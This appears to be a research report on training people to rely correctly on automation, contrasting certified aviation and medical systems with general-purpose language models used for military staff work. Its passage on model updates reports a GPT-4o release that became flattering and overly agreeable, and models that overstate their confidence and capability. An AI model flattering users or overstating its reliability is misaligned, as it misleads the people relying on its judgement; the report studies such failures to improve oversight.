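# Training People to Rely on Automation: Certified, Narrow Systems and General-Purpose Language Models

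## What reliance training is and why its target matters

Reliance training teaches people who work with automated systems when to accept a system's output and when to overrule it. Pilots get it for autopilots and cockpit computers, and clinicians get it, less uniformly, for software that reads scans or checks prescriptions. According to the usual explanation, the training works as much because of the machine as because of the teaching. An authority has certified the machine, its maker has stated its purpose, engineers have listed the ways it fails, and somebody has measured how often it is right, so an instructor can turn this information into lessons. Armed forces now want the same skill from officers who use general-purpose language models, but instructors have much less of this information about these models, which are text-generating AI systems offered for any task a user can describe.

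Reliance training exists to counter automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that this bias leads even knowledgeable users into obvious mistakes. Its cases come from Tesla's driver-assistance system, incidents on Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defence.

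Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from a system, and an omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alert. If someone types the wrong weight into a cockpit computer and it gives a take-off speed far too low for a fully loaded aircraft, a crew that uses that speed makes a commission error. If the automatic throttle stops holding the aircraft's speed during the approach to landing, a crew that misses the falling speed shown on the instruments because no alarm sounded makes an omission error. Both errors can also occur when radiologists use software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow makes a commission error. If she passes a scan that she would have queried on her own, because the software left a tumour unmarked, she makes an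 omission error.

The training aims to produce calibrated reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Trainees can fail by trusting the system too much or too little, and a total score can hide which mistake they are making. Suppose mammogram software is right on 95 of every 100 scans. A radiologist who accepts every output also gets 95 right but catches none of the five errors. A second radiologist catches all five but wrongly overrules the software on ten other scans, so she gets 90 right. The first has the higher score, although he hasn't learned when to doubt the software. An instructor therefore needs two rates: how often trainees accept correct output (100% for the first radiologist, about 89% for the second) and how often they reject wrong output (0% and 100%). Calculating either rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong.

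The training target is the system that a course teaches people to rely on correctly. It matters because what people learn about one system may not hold for another. A radiologist who has learned that a product tends to miss faint tumours in dense tissue will look harder at dense tissue. If a rival product, or the next version of the same one, has different weaknesses, she may be looking hardest in the wrong place.

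### A language model at a staff desk

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a large body of writing to predict the next word fragment, then adjust it so that it continues a request with text that reads as a useful answer. When an officer types a question, the program computes a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer ends. The choice is usually partly random, so the same request can yield different answers. No step in this basic procedure checks whether a sentence is true, and a false statement reads as fluently as a true one. Many products also fetch passages from documents or the web and add them to the request. This gives the model better material, but the answer can still misrepresent those passages.

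Staff work means the estimates, summaries, plans, orders and briefings that officers and analysts prepare for a commander. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) draws on experience in the Pentagon, the White House and the intelligence community to describe it as a cycle of five stages: a requirement arrives, an agency assigns it, someone analyses the problem, the analysis becomes a paper or a decision brief, and someone follows it through. Some requirements recur every year, while others arrive half-formed and by word of mouth. Canter favours automating much of this work, but the risks he identifies include distrusting valid machine output and giving in to automation bias under stress.

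An intelligence officer has forty reports from patrols and observers, and must give the commander a one-page estimate of which enemy forces are nearby and what they will probably do next. A language model can draft the page in seconds. Two patrols saw the same six vehicles an hour apart, but the draft counts twelve. It also leaves out a report of fuel trucks moving at night. If the officer passes on the count of twelve, he makes a commission error. If he never opens the report about the fuel trucks because nothing in the draft pointed to it, he makes an omission error, like an operator who misses a problem because no alarm sounded. Both errors can be found by checking the draft against the forty reports. The prediction of what the enemy will do is harder to check, because nobody can tell whether it was right until later, and even a wrong forecast may have been reasonable.

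Real cases come close to this. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other American commands, built about 33 AI tools in the first two weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. The article relies on a single DefenseScoop interview with the command's chief data and AI officer. One tool collected State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect the command's work, such as cables about overflight restrictions. Another gave the commander a summary of the previous 24 hours in about 15 seconds, a job that the official said used to take four to five people hours. Nobody outside the command has confirmed the time savings. An officer using the cable tool could make an omission error, because someone who reads only the selected cables would not notice that the tool had missed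 a relevant one.

### GenAI.mil and the Marine Corps course

The largest setting for such use is GenAI.mil, which gives the workforce of the US Department of Defense (the current administration calls it the Department of War) access to commercial language models. The department opened the platform in December 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all personnel in a memo that "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

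Many people followed the instruction. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported that James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, said on 22 September 2026 that 1.7 million people had used the platform, out of a workforce of 3 million. Mazol added that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day, and that roughly 80,000 people in the department had used it at all when the administration took office. A day after that article appeared, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported that a senior official had given the higher figure in the title. A weekly figure cannot exceed a running total, so the two officials counted different things or one of them was wrong. The lower number fits the department's other statements better. Its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) gave a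 total of over 1.6 million in June, and the department announced 1.7 million at the end of August.

At launch the platform offered only a version of Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, both approved for sensitive but unclassified information. Anthropic's Claude is not on the platform, after a dispute over the company's refusal to allow its use for autonomous weapons or surveillance. Mazol said that the department would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, where much intelligence work takes place. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* mentions plans for further models. A course built around the one model available in December 2025 would have covered only one of the three available nine months later.

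Users can choose whichever model they like. An unnamed defence official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text, and said that if workers "prefer one for a certain task, they can use it". The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* presents the three models as a way to get a first, second and third opinion. That is sensible advice if the models make different mistakes. But if they were trained on much the same text, or are given the same faulty report, three matching answers may be little better evidence than one.

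Formal teaching about AI is limited compared with how widely it is used. The Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* requires every active-duty and reserve Marine to finish an online course of about 45 minutes by 31 December 2026. A spokesman told Military Times that the course uses interviews with experts to introduce key concepts, practical uses and responsible use, and that it promotes awareness rather than technical expertise. Marines take it only once, according to Semper Admin Portal's *Basic AI Course (Mandatory)*, a plain-language guide to the order. The Corps is preparing intermediate and advanced courses. The basic course is a form of AI literacy training, which teaches how AI systems in general work and fail rather than facts about one system. Whether such training changes how people rely on a model has to be tested in trials.

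The main protection is a rule. In the Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), a message to the whole service, the Corps describes generative AI tools as "non-deterministic" and warns of inaccurate, biased or incomplete output. It makes every user responsible for verifying output before official use, and accountable for whatever product results. Separate Marine Corps guidance is blunter: users should "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". (Since October 2026 the Corps has written "Super Intelligence" for AI in official papers. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* notes that the rules on responsible use stay the same.)

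Following the rule literally would not be calibrated reliance, because users would be equally suspicious of right and wrong output. It could also cancel the time savings that justify using the tool, since a 15-second summary saves little time if someone then repeats the hours of reading behind it. The rule has some merit because checking a draft is often faster than writing one, but an officer with one hour to check forty reports still has to decide where to look most carefully. A pilot or radiologist can decide this partly from knowledge of the particular machine.

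### The argument that the old training does not transfer

The case for doubting that aviation and medical methods will work here has four steps.

1. Reliance training teaches facts about one machine.
2. Those facts exist because an authority certified the machine, its maker confined it to stated uses, engineers analysed its failures and testers measured its accuracy.
3. A general-purpose language model in staff work lacks these conditions, or has them only in a much weaker form.
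4. Training methods that need those facts therefore do not transfer to it.

In the second step, certification means an authority's formal approval that a fixed version of a system meets a safety or performance standard for a stated use. Intended use means the tasks, users and conditions the system has been approved or tested for. A failure catalogue lists the ways a system can fail, with the conditions, signs and response for each. A performance figure is a measured rate of correct or incorrect output on a defined set of cases.

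A 2026 paper on military AI by ARI, an American policy group, supports the second and third steps. Older air-defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot run on fixed if-then rules, so engineers can in principle trace every output back to an input. Machine-learning systems learn their rules from data, and their performance drops on unfamiliar inputs in ways that designers cannot reliably predict. ARI argues that these failures also come without the warning signs that operators of earlier military software learned to recognise. ARI's subject is weapons, where people may have seconds to react, while a staff officer usually has longer. But the point about warning signs also applies to staff work, because a draft estimate with an invented reference looks just like a sound one.

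GenAI.mil's own documents support much of the third step. In its release on ChatGPT Mil, the Department of War says the tool supports planning, policy, logistics and administration. Each of these fields includes hundreds of tasks, and the release gives no accuracy rate for any field. Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform* warns Marines that the tools can fabricate references, miscount, misquote and give wrong answers in a confident tone. The warning is true and useful, but it falls short of a failure catalogue because it doesn't explain when a miscount is likely, what one looks like or what to do beyond checking everything.

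The first step of the argument is the weakest, because pilots and clinicians learn habits as well as facts about a particular machine. A habit, such as comparing two instruments before acting on either, may carry over to a different machine. This is consistent with the conclusion, which covers only "methods that need those facts". But the argument does not show how many methods need them, so it is unclear how much the conclusion rules out.

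### Three replies

One reply is that the conditions were never fully met in aviation or medicine. The cases that Kahn and colleagues chose suggest this, since Boeing and Airbus airliners are certified and flown by trained crews. ARI also concedes that the rule-based air-defence systems have produced tragic accidents. But such cases could support two different conclusions. Pilots may have managed with partial knowledge of their machines because something else in their training made up for it, and that may help a staff officer too. Or reliance training may always have been less effective than its reputation suggests, which would weaken the case for copying it. Deciding between these conclusions requires evidence about what the courses taught and what effect they had.

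Another reply accepts the third step for today's open-ended use but proposes narrowing that use. An organisation that limits a language model to a few tasks can test it on those tasks, list the failures and measure accuracy. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a step in this direction, an Army chatbot for recruiters called Staff Sgt. Star that draws on a curated set of approved Army processes and guidance. A recruiter can ask which waiver an applicant needs, and the regulations determine whether the answer is right. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has also called for models that are "fit for purpose", though his concern was the shortage of computing power. But narrowing a model removes part of its appeal. A tool tested on waivers is of little help when a general asks an unexpected question in a corridor, and according to Canter,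 staff officers get many such requests.

The third reply, from critics of training, is that training is the wrong remedy and the problem should be addressed mainly through design. ARI calls brittleness and opacity "upstream design problems, not operator problems", and argues that most of the conditions for real oversight are settled by the time a system is in service. It wants Congress to require certification before the government awards a contract, with a standard document for each system that lists its known failures and appropriate uses. That document would give instructors some of the facts identified as missing in the third step, so certification and training could support each other in practice. Kahn and colleagues hold that training, design and organisational processes can all reduce automation bias. ARI's argument is strongest where a person has no time to think. Training may matter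 more in an office, where someone can open the source documents before the paper goes to the commander.

### What a training method needs

Whether the argument applies to a method depends on whether the method needs facts about the machine, an answer key, or neither. An answer key is an independent way to tell afterward whether an output was right.

A lesson on when an autopilot disconnects requires facts about that autopilot, and instructors can't teach an equivalent lesson on a language model if nobody has established the equivalent facts. Practice with feedback, in which trainees judge a series of outputs and learn after each one whether they judged well, doesn't require an account of how the machine works, but it does require an answer key. Whether a key exists depends mostly on the task. There is one for a total in a supply table or a quotation from a cable, but there may not be one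 for a judgement about enemy intentions for months, if ever. Instructors can sometimes create a key with a planted error, a mistake deliberately put into a system's output to see whether trainees catch it. Other methods require neither facts about the system nor a key. For example, an officer can write down her own estimate before she opens the model's draft, whatever the model or subject.

A method that needs neither will transfer easily, but that doesn't show that it improves anyone's judgement. Testing this always requires an answer key, because calibrated reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, and a researcher can't measure it without knowing which outputs were right. Half a million people using language models almost daily will therefore not learn calibration from experience alone, because their impression of how well the model has done leaves out the errors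 they didn't notice.

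## What certification gives an instructor

In aviation, many of the facts an instructor teaches come from certification, because a manufacturer has to produce them to win approval and the regulator then turns some of them into training. But "certified" can mean that a system is safe enough for a stated use, that the approval applies to one fixed version of it, or that the system is secure enough to hold sensitive data. An airliner's certificate covers safety and version, which are the two that help an instructor, while a data-security approval may cover neither.

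### From failure analysis to lesson

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of American airliners. The current text of section 25.1309 of its airworthiness standards, published in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires equipment failures to be rarer the worse their effects. A catastrophic failure, which would kill many people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from any single fault. A hazardous failure, such as one that overloads the crew so much that nobody can rely on them to do their work accurately, must be "extremely remote". A major failure, which significantly adds to the crew's workload or reduces safety margins, must be "remote".

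The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance on meeting this rule, gives numerical limits for the rule's terms. A major failure should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a catastrophic one once in a billion. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, too long to confirm by flying, so engineers calculate the rate of catastrophic failures from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose a backup can fail unnoticed, and regular checks keep the chance that it has already failed to 1 in 1,000. If the main part fails once in a million hours, both will be out of action about once in a billion hours. Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the failures are independent, so engineers must also look for a common cause, such as a leak that could disable both parts.

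To get an aircraft certified, a manufacturer has to write down how each system can fail, how the failure affects the aircraft, how the crew will notice it and what they should do. This record gives an instructor most of a failure catalogue. The aircraft must also alert the crew to unsafe conditions in time for them to act. The manufacturer must put the procedures for use after a failure in an FAA-approved flight manual, along with the operating limits that pilots must obey by law. An instructor can use this manual to teach what each warning means and what steps to take.

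Certification also depends on training. According to the FAA, engineers cannot yet calculate the probability that a crew will make a mistake. If specialists judge that pilots will recognise a warning and can respond without being overloaded, the safety analysis may treat the response as successful. An aircraft can therefore be certified partly on the assumption that pilots will know what to do.

The next stage is the Flight Standardization Board, a group of FAA staff who work out what training a type of aircraft needs. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) describes the process. For a new type, pilots chosen by the board take the manufacturer's proposed course, and the board then tests them to find out whether the course worked. The FAA uses the board's report as the basis for approving airlines' own programmes. Boards for airliners must now include airline pilots of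 varying experience from American and foreign carriers, according to Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*. Instructors therefore receive lessons that have been tried out on pilots, as well as facts about the aircraft.

When an aircraft changes, pilots who already fly it may need differences training, which covers what is new. The board grades the differences from A to E, and each grade sets the least demanding form of training an airline may use.

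| Level | Kind of difference | Minimum teaching |
|---|---|---|
| A | Minor or obvious, such as a radio panel in a new place | Reading a bulletin or a revised manual page |
| B | A system or procedure that needs explaining | A lecture, video or computer-based lesson |
| C | A change that affects skill at part of a task | Practice on a device that reproduces the system |
| D | A change that affects whole flying tasks | Practice on a device that flies manoeuvres in real time |
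| E | Greater than level D can cover | Usually a separate type rating, the endorsement a pilot needs to command that aircraft |

An airline may teach at a higher level than the board requires but not at a lower one, so it can't replace simulator practice with a lecture. The FAA accepts that knowledge of a particular system, such as a flight management computer, "may be readily transferable" between related aircraft that carry it. This suggests that reliance training can apply to more than one machine. But the board gives credit for such knowledge after comparing the aircraft, which it can do because the manufacturer has documented both.

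### The medical route

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets most AI medical devices onto the market through clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker must then supply labelling, which for software includes the instructions for use. For programs that help radiologists find and assess abnormalities on scans, the federal device rules (21 CFR 892.2090) require the labelling to contain a good deal of teaching material, including the intended users, how they should read scans with the software, the training they need to do so, and situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality.

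A hospital instructor therefore starts with many of the same facts as a flight instructor. But no equivalent of the Flight Standardization Board tests the training course on radiologists, and radiologists don't need a type rating for each product. The FDA regulates what the maker sells and largely leaves the practice of medicine to doctors, hospitals and the states. A product stays cleared even if the hospital that installs it circulates only a login and a user guide, so certification in medicine often produces the facts without requiring anyone to learn them.

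### What GenAI.mil's approval covers

The approval behind GenAI.mil concerns the data it may process. *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (Edwards, 2026) describes a memo of 28 January 2026 in which Navy leaders told all their commands to move to the platform by 30 April. The platform is certified at Impact Level 5, a Pentagon security grade for cloud services, and may process controlled unclassified information (sensitive material below the level of secret). Users may not enter protected health information or personally identifiable information.

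The approval lets instructors teach a definite answer to "May I paste this document into the system?", and trainees can practise on examples until they get it right. But it doesn't establish that the system's output is true. The draft estimate that counted twelve vehicles instead of six could come from a platform that meets every requirement of Impact Level 5. Because airliners and cloud services are both called "certified", an officer could easily take the word as a judgement on the platform's answers, and a course should correct that impression early.

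The Navy's designation covers the platform, whichever models it offers, so it doesn't tie users to one version either. Edwards reports that the Navy intended to update the memo twice a year to reflect new capabilities. An instructor therefore can't infer from the approval that the model in next month's class will behave like the one in last month's.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX went through the whole aviation certification process, and two of the aircraft still crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The original version relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor was wrong, so MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

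Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' operating manual and their training. The Flight Standardization Board had set the differences from the previous 737 at level B, so pilots could move to the MAX without a simulator session. Boeing had a strong reason to want that result. The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft revealed that the company had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots turned out to need simulator training. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for the training decision about how MCAS worked. (A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.)

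Boeing's safety analysis rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a major failure, because the company expected pilots to recognise the problem and counter it quickly. The rule against single faults applies to catastrophic failures, so MCAS could be approved even though it depended on one sensor. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses without simulating the faulty sensor, which would have set off several other alarms at the same time. Boeing had also not described to pilots the failure it was relying on them to handle.

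Certification does not guarantee that trainees learn the facts about a system. Boeing's engineers knew what MCAS did, but the people who wrote the manual and set the training either left it out or didn't know enough to insist on including it.

It's less clear that the missing facts would have saved the aircraft. The day before the first crash, another Lion Air crew flew the same aeroplane with the same fault. They had never heard of MCAS either, but, with a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut off the electric motor that moves the tail, as in the general procedure for a tail that moves by itself, and landed safely. The crew on the next flight did not find that solution. Before the second crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, Boeing and the FAA had issued instructions for the failure. That crew, who had at least some of the facts, used the cut-off switches but could not turn the trim wheel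 by hand at the speed they were flying, and the electric system was on again when MCAS made its final push. Three flights are too few to establish how much such knowledge is worth, but they are evidence against treating it as either indispensable or sufficient.

Certification can still help instructors, as the MAX's return to service shows. Before the FAA let the plane fly again in late 2020, it required revised procedures, simulator training that included MCAS, and new software that compared both sensors. Once the regulator had the facts, it could require every airline to teach them. Congress also told the FAA to demand clearer records of failure modes and of how quickly pilots respond to them, and the agency included that requirement in its 2024 guidance.

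Developers of a language model could disclose everything they know about it and still not give an instructor enough information. Engineers designed MCAS, so someone could have written a page about it. A model's tendency to count one convoy twice is a by-product of training, and its developers may never have noticed it.

### When the model changes

Drivers already get software updates without differences training. Kahn and colleagues describe how, in December 2023, Tesla responded to a safety investigation by recalling two million cars and sending them new driver-assistance software over the air. Drivers got a written summary that they could ignore, with no training or test. Users of a language model may get even less, because a provider can change the model's behaviour without changing anything on the screen.

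Newer versions are usually better overall, but they don't improve evenly. OpenAI's system card for its o3 model, published in April 2025, included a test of questions about people. The older o1 model answered 47% correctly and made false claims on 16%, while o3 answered 59% correctly but made false claims on 33%. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, both correct and false. Other models have since replaced both, so these figures are no guide to current accuracy, but they show that a course can go out of date because a newer model is worse in some respect. An officer who had learned that o1 tended to hold back when unsure would have trusted o3 too much.

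A model's behaviour can also change in ways that a count of factual errors wouldn't reveal. In the same month, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, GPT-4o, days after releasing it, because the model had become flattering and too ready to agree with users. The company said its routine tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. This matters for staff work because an officer who asks a model to find flaws in his plan may take its approval as evidence that there are few, when the model has just become more agreeable.

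Other parts of the system can change besides the model. Edwards notes that GenAI.mil also lets users add documents, search the web and keep earlier conversations. If the platform's operators improve the document search, the same model may stop missing relevant reports. If they change its standing instructions, it may start leaving out the caveats that officers used to decide where to look. If a course records only the model's name, its records won't show either change.

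Suppose a headquarters tests a model on 100 intelligence summaries. The model counts the same vehicles twice in eight summaries and omits an important report in four, so the instructor tells officers to look for duplicates first. After an update, it double-counts in three summaries but omits a report in nine. The total is twelve errors both times, so a single score would show no change, but the instructor's advice now has officers looking first for the less common error. With only 100 summaries, the rise from four omissions to nine could easily be chance. The headquarters would need to test each version on nearly 400 summaries to have an 80% chance of confirming a change of that size.

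Differences training for language models would have to start from tests like this one. An aircraft manufacturer can list what it has redesigned, and the board can work through the list. Retraining a model can change its behaviour on tasks that nobody meant to affect, so the staff would have to find the differences by giving the old and new versions the same material. They would need notice of each change, temporary access to both versions, a set of tasks with known answers, and repeated runs to allow for the randomness in a model's answers. The FAA's grades could then be a rough guide to the training required. A note would be enough for a new button, but if the model had developed a tendency to omit reports, officers would need to practise finding omissions before using it for real work.

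This would be expensive if every office did it for three models that change several times a year. Having one central team run the tests and send the results to instructors would be much cheaper. Another option is to keep a fixed version in use for the length of a course or an exercise. That means going without improvements for some months, and the provider would have to agree to keep the old version running.

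Under the FDA's predetermined change control plans, a device maker describes in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what the risks are. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application. This works because the maker can say what the device is for and what would count as making it worse. A provider of a general-purpose model could write such a plan for a few tasks, but hardly for all of them.

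### Where regulators stand

European regulators have gone furthest towards detailed rules for learned systems in aviation. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, for a three-month consultation. EASA presents it as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, it covers systems that learn from labelled examples or find patterns in unlabelled data, and only where they assist people or work alongside them. It leaves generative AI, which includes language models, for later. The proposal is a general framework, and *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to write the framework into the rules for particular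 parts of aviation.

The agency is also widening its technical guidance. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a draft concept paper that adds systems trained by trial and error, systems that reason with explicit symbols, and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) still listed both documents as proposals in a paper for a September conference of aviation directors. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, doesn't want the new category to lower standards. Quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it argues that calling a system AI does not make "a lower level of control or understanding" necessary.

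The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned systems, which are fixed before they enter service, from learning systems, which keep changing in use. It favours starting with lower-risk uses and building on experience. The roadmap is a plan for developing approval methods, so a manufacturer can't yet certify anything against it. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the FAA already has the legal power to regulate AI on aircraft and in air traffic control, but needs to update its methods for software assurance, testing, staff training and pilot licensing. Most language models count as learned systems under the FAA's distinction because their internal settings stay fixed between releases, but the difficulty for an instructor is that new releases arrive so often.

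The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed medical devices that use generative AI in November 2024, and those for mental health in November 2025. The committee gives advice but doesn't set requirements. The FDA's authority depends on what a maker intends its product to do, so the agency normally doesn't regulate a general chatbot that nobody markets for medical use.

Staff work has no regulator of this kind. Corrigan and colleagues acknowledge that some generative chatbots may not fit clearly within any existing agency's authority. The armed services could fill the role themselves, as they already do when they certify the airworthiness of their own aircraft. But an aircraft has a defined set of missions to test it against, while whoever certified a general-purpose model would first have to decide which of its many possible tasks the certificate should cover.

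## Knowing which tasks a system is for

An intended use can be narrow. The FDA might clear a mammography program only for radiologists (the users) looking for signs of cancer (the task) on routine scans of women without symptoms (the conditions). Engineers who work on automated driving use a related term, the operational design domain, which covers only the conditions. SAE International, which writes standards for the car industry, uses it to mean the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances that a driving system is designed to handle. If the maker requires an alert driver and the driver is asleep on a dry motorway at noon, the car may be inside this domain but outside its intended use.

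Limits like these usually mark how far the maker's evidence goes. A system may work well outside them, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Teaching a limit

When a system has a limit, an instructor can teach people where it is, how to tell that they are getting close to it, and what to do once they pass it. An autoland system, for example, follows radio beams down to the runway and lands the aircraft, mainly so that crews can land in fog. Its typical limits on a Boeing 737-800 in low visibility are a headwind of 25 knots and a crosswind of 20 knots.

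The tower reports the wind's speed and direction, so pilots have to work out the crosswind. For a wind of speed V at an angle θ to the runway, the crosswind is V sin θ and the headwind is V cos θ. A 24-knot wind at 50 degrees gives a crosswind of about 18 knots and a headwind of about 15, which is within both limits. If the wind shifts to 60 degrees, the crosswind rises to about 21 knots and the crew may no longer use autoland, even though the wind is no stronger. A pilot who listens only for the speed would miss this, so the instructor teaches trainees to follow the direction too.

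The crew's next step depends on visibility. If the runway is in sight, the captain can land by hand, because the 737 can handle a stronger crosswind with a pilot at the controls. In fog, the crew has to break off the approach and may have to fly to another airport, which requires enough fuel and an early decision. An instructor can have trainees practice both cases in a simulator by changing the wind during the approach, and there will be no dispute afterwards about whether they should have continued.

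The same lesson applies to the mammography software. If a woman has found a lump, her scan is no longer routine screening. The radiologist can see this from the referral, and should read the scan without relying on the software and order any further tests the lump requires.

### When people cross the line

Doctors in the United States may legally use a drug or device for a purpose the FDA hasn't approved, which is called off-label use. The approval mainly restricts what the manufacturer may promote. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of American prescriptions for common drugs were off-label, and that nearly three quarters of those had little or no scientific support. Off-label use can still be good medicine. Pediatricians, for example, often have no approved alternative because the trials enrolled only adults.

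Clinicians may use software for a task it wasn't cleared for without realising it. Some programs scan brain images for a blocked large artery, a cause of severe strokes, and alert a specialist to look at suspicious cases sooner. The FDA cleared these programs for prioritising cases, and in April 2022 it wrote to healthcare providers, concerned that some didn't know this and might be using them for diagnosis. Some of the programs don't check every large artery in the brain, so a doctor who assumes that no alert means no blockage may miss one, which is an omission error.

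Pilots have also used automation outside its limits. In November 2011, the crew of a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 chose to land automatically at Munich in weather that didn't require it. When visibility is poor, controllers keep other aircraft away from where they could distort the radio beam that guides landing aircraft. They don't have to do this in better weather, and the crew hadn't told the tower they were landing automatically. A departing aircraft disturbed the beam, and the 777 ran off the runway onto the grass. Nobody on board was seriously hurt.

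A stated limit clearly doesn't keep people within it, but it does let others notice when they exceed it. The FDA could write its letter because it had a record of what the software was for, and the investigators at Munich could compare the landing with the conditions autoland requires. These cases also call for different remedies. Teaching can help a clinician who doesn't know what the software is for, but it will do less for a doctor who knows the label and has decided to ignore it, perhaps with good reason.

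### An adviser that answers everything

A language model will attempt almost any request. It refuses some, but mostly because its developer considers them harmful, so users can learn little from its refusals about what it does well. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) warns that this versatility can create an "illusion of universal competence". A pilot can calculate before landing that the crosswind is 21 knots, but an officer has no comparable measurement for a model's answer, which reads equally well whether it is right or wrong.

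*A Pilot Study*, by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, tested a language-model adviser with 23 volunteer pilots. They flew a small propeller aircraft, the Beech G36, in a simulator, in two scenarios based on real accidents at mountain airports. Eleven pilots had an adviser built on Claude 3 Opus, a language model from 2024, with access to aircraft manuals, instructional videos and runway information. The rest had LISA, a program that compared the state of the flight with past accidents and gave short warnings without being asked.

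In the first scenario the engine was losing power, and pilots could pass only by abandoning the take-off. All the pilots with the language model took off and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA avoided the accident. In the second scenario the engine worked, but the air was hot and thin and the aircraft was at its maximum weight. The pilots had to take off with the flaps up, which goes against what many pilots have learned, because most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly lowered.

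Nine of the eleven pilots with the language model didn't consult it in the second scenario. The other two did, but it gave them wrong advice about the flaps, and both crashed. The correct setting was in the aircraft's 419-page handbook, which the pilots had been able to read while planning the flight.

The evidence on following the model's wrong advice therefore comes from two pilots in one scenario. It can't establish that the advice caused their crashes, because five of the nine pilots who ignored the model also crashed, and no group flew without an assistant. LISA's better results don't establish this either, since its designers built it around accidents like these. But the case does show how a trained user can accept an error. The model's answer would have been right for most of the aircraft these pilots had learned on, so it matched what they already expected.

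Arnold and colleagues think the nine pilots ignored the model because the first scenario had left them frustrated and distrustful. By ignoring it, they avoided its bad advice about flaps. But they had dismissed the model as a whole, so they would also have missed any correct answers it could have given.

### Hard for people, easy for the model

The difficulty of a task is a reasonable guide to whether a human assistant can do it. A commander who knows that a junior analyst can write a sound assessment of enemy intentions will assume that the analyst can also count vehicles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), however, describes the abilities of general-purpose AI as "jagged", because leading systems do very well on difficult tests but still fail at some basic tasks.

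*Artificial Effort* (2026) gave language models the small tasks that economists use in experiments to make people exert effort. The models got every addition problem right and scored 94% on decoding letters, but they were still weak at counting the zeros in a grid, which people find less demanding. This was partly because counting zeros requires visual search, so the result may not apply to a model that receives its reports as text.

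Researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton found a different kind of gap when they rewrote famous logic and mathematics puzzles so that the answers became trivial (*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, 2025). Leading models often failed the easy versions, even when they could solve differently worded problems that needed the same logic. One cause was statistical shortcuts, in which a model follows a familiar pattern instead of working through the problem. The equivalent in staff work might be an order that looks routine but reverses one standard condition.

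*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that the problems that are hard for people and those that are hard for models diverge as models become more capable, so this mismatch may grow. A stronger model solves more of the problems that people consider difficult, so a person's sense of difficulty predicts its remaining errors less well.

*SciPredict* (2026), however, asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments, and they did better on those that human experts rated as easier to predict. An expert's sense of difficulty may therefore still help predict how well a model will do in some fields. An instructor could test this by having officers rate the difficulty of a set of tasks before seeing how the model does on them.

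Asking the model is less promising. In *SciPredict*, models' reported confidence did not separate their right answers from their wrong ones. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on a graduate economics exam, found that they could pick out the very hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings otherwise had little to do with how often they succeeded. The results in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) are a little better. Every model tested overestimated how many of 1,140 programming tasks it would solve, but most were better than chance at predicting which ones. An officer who asks "Can you do this reliably?" may get a slightly informative answer, but it is likely to be too optimistic.

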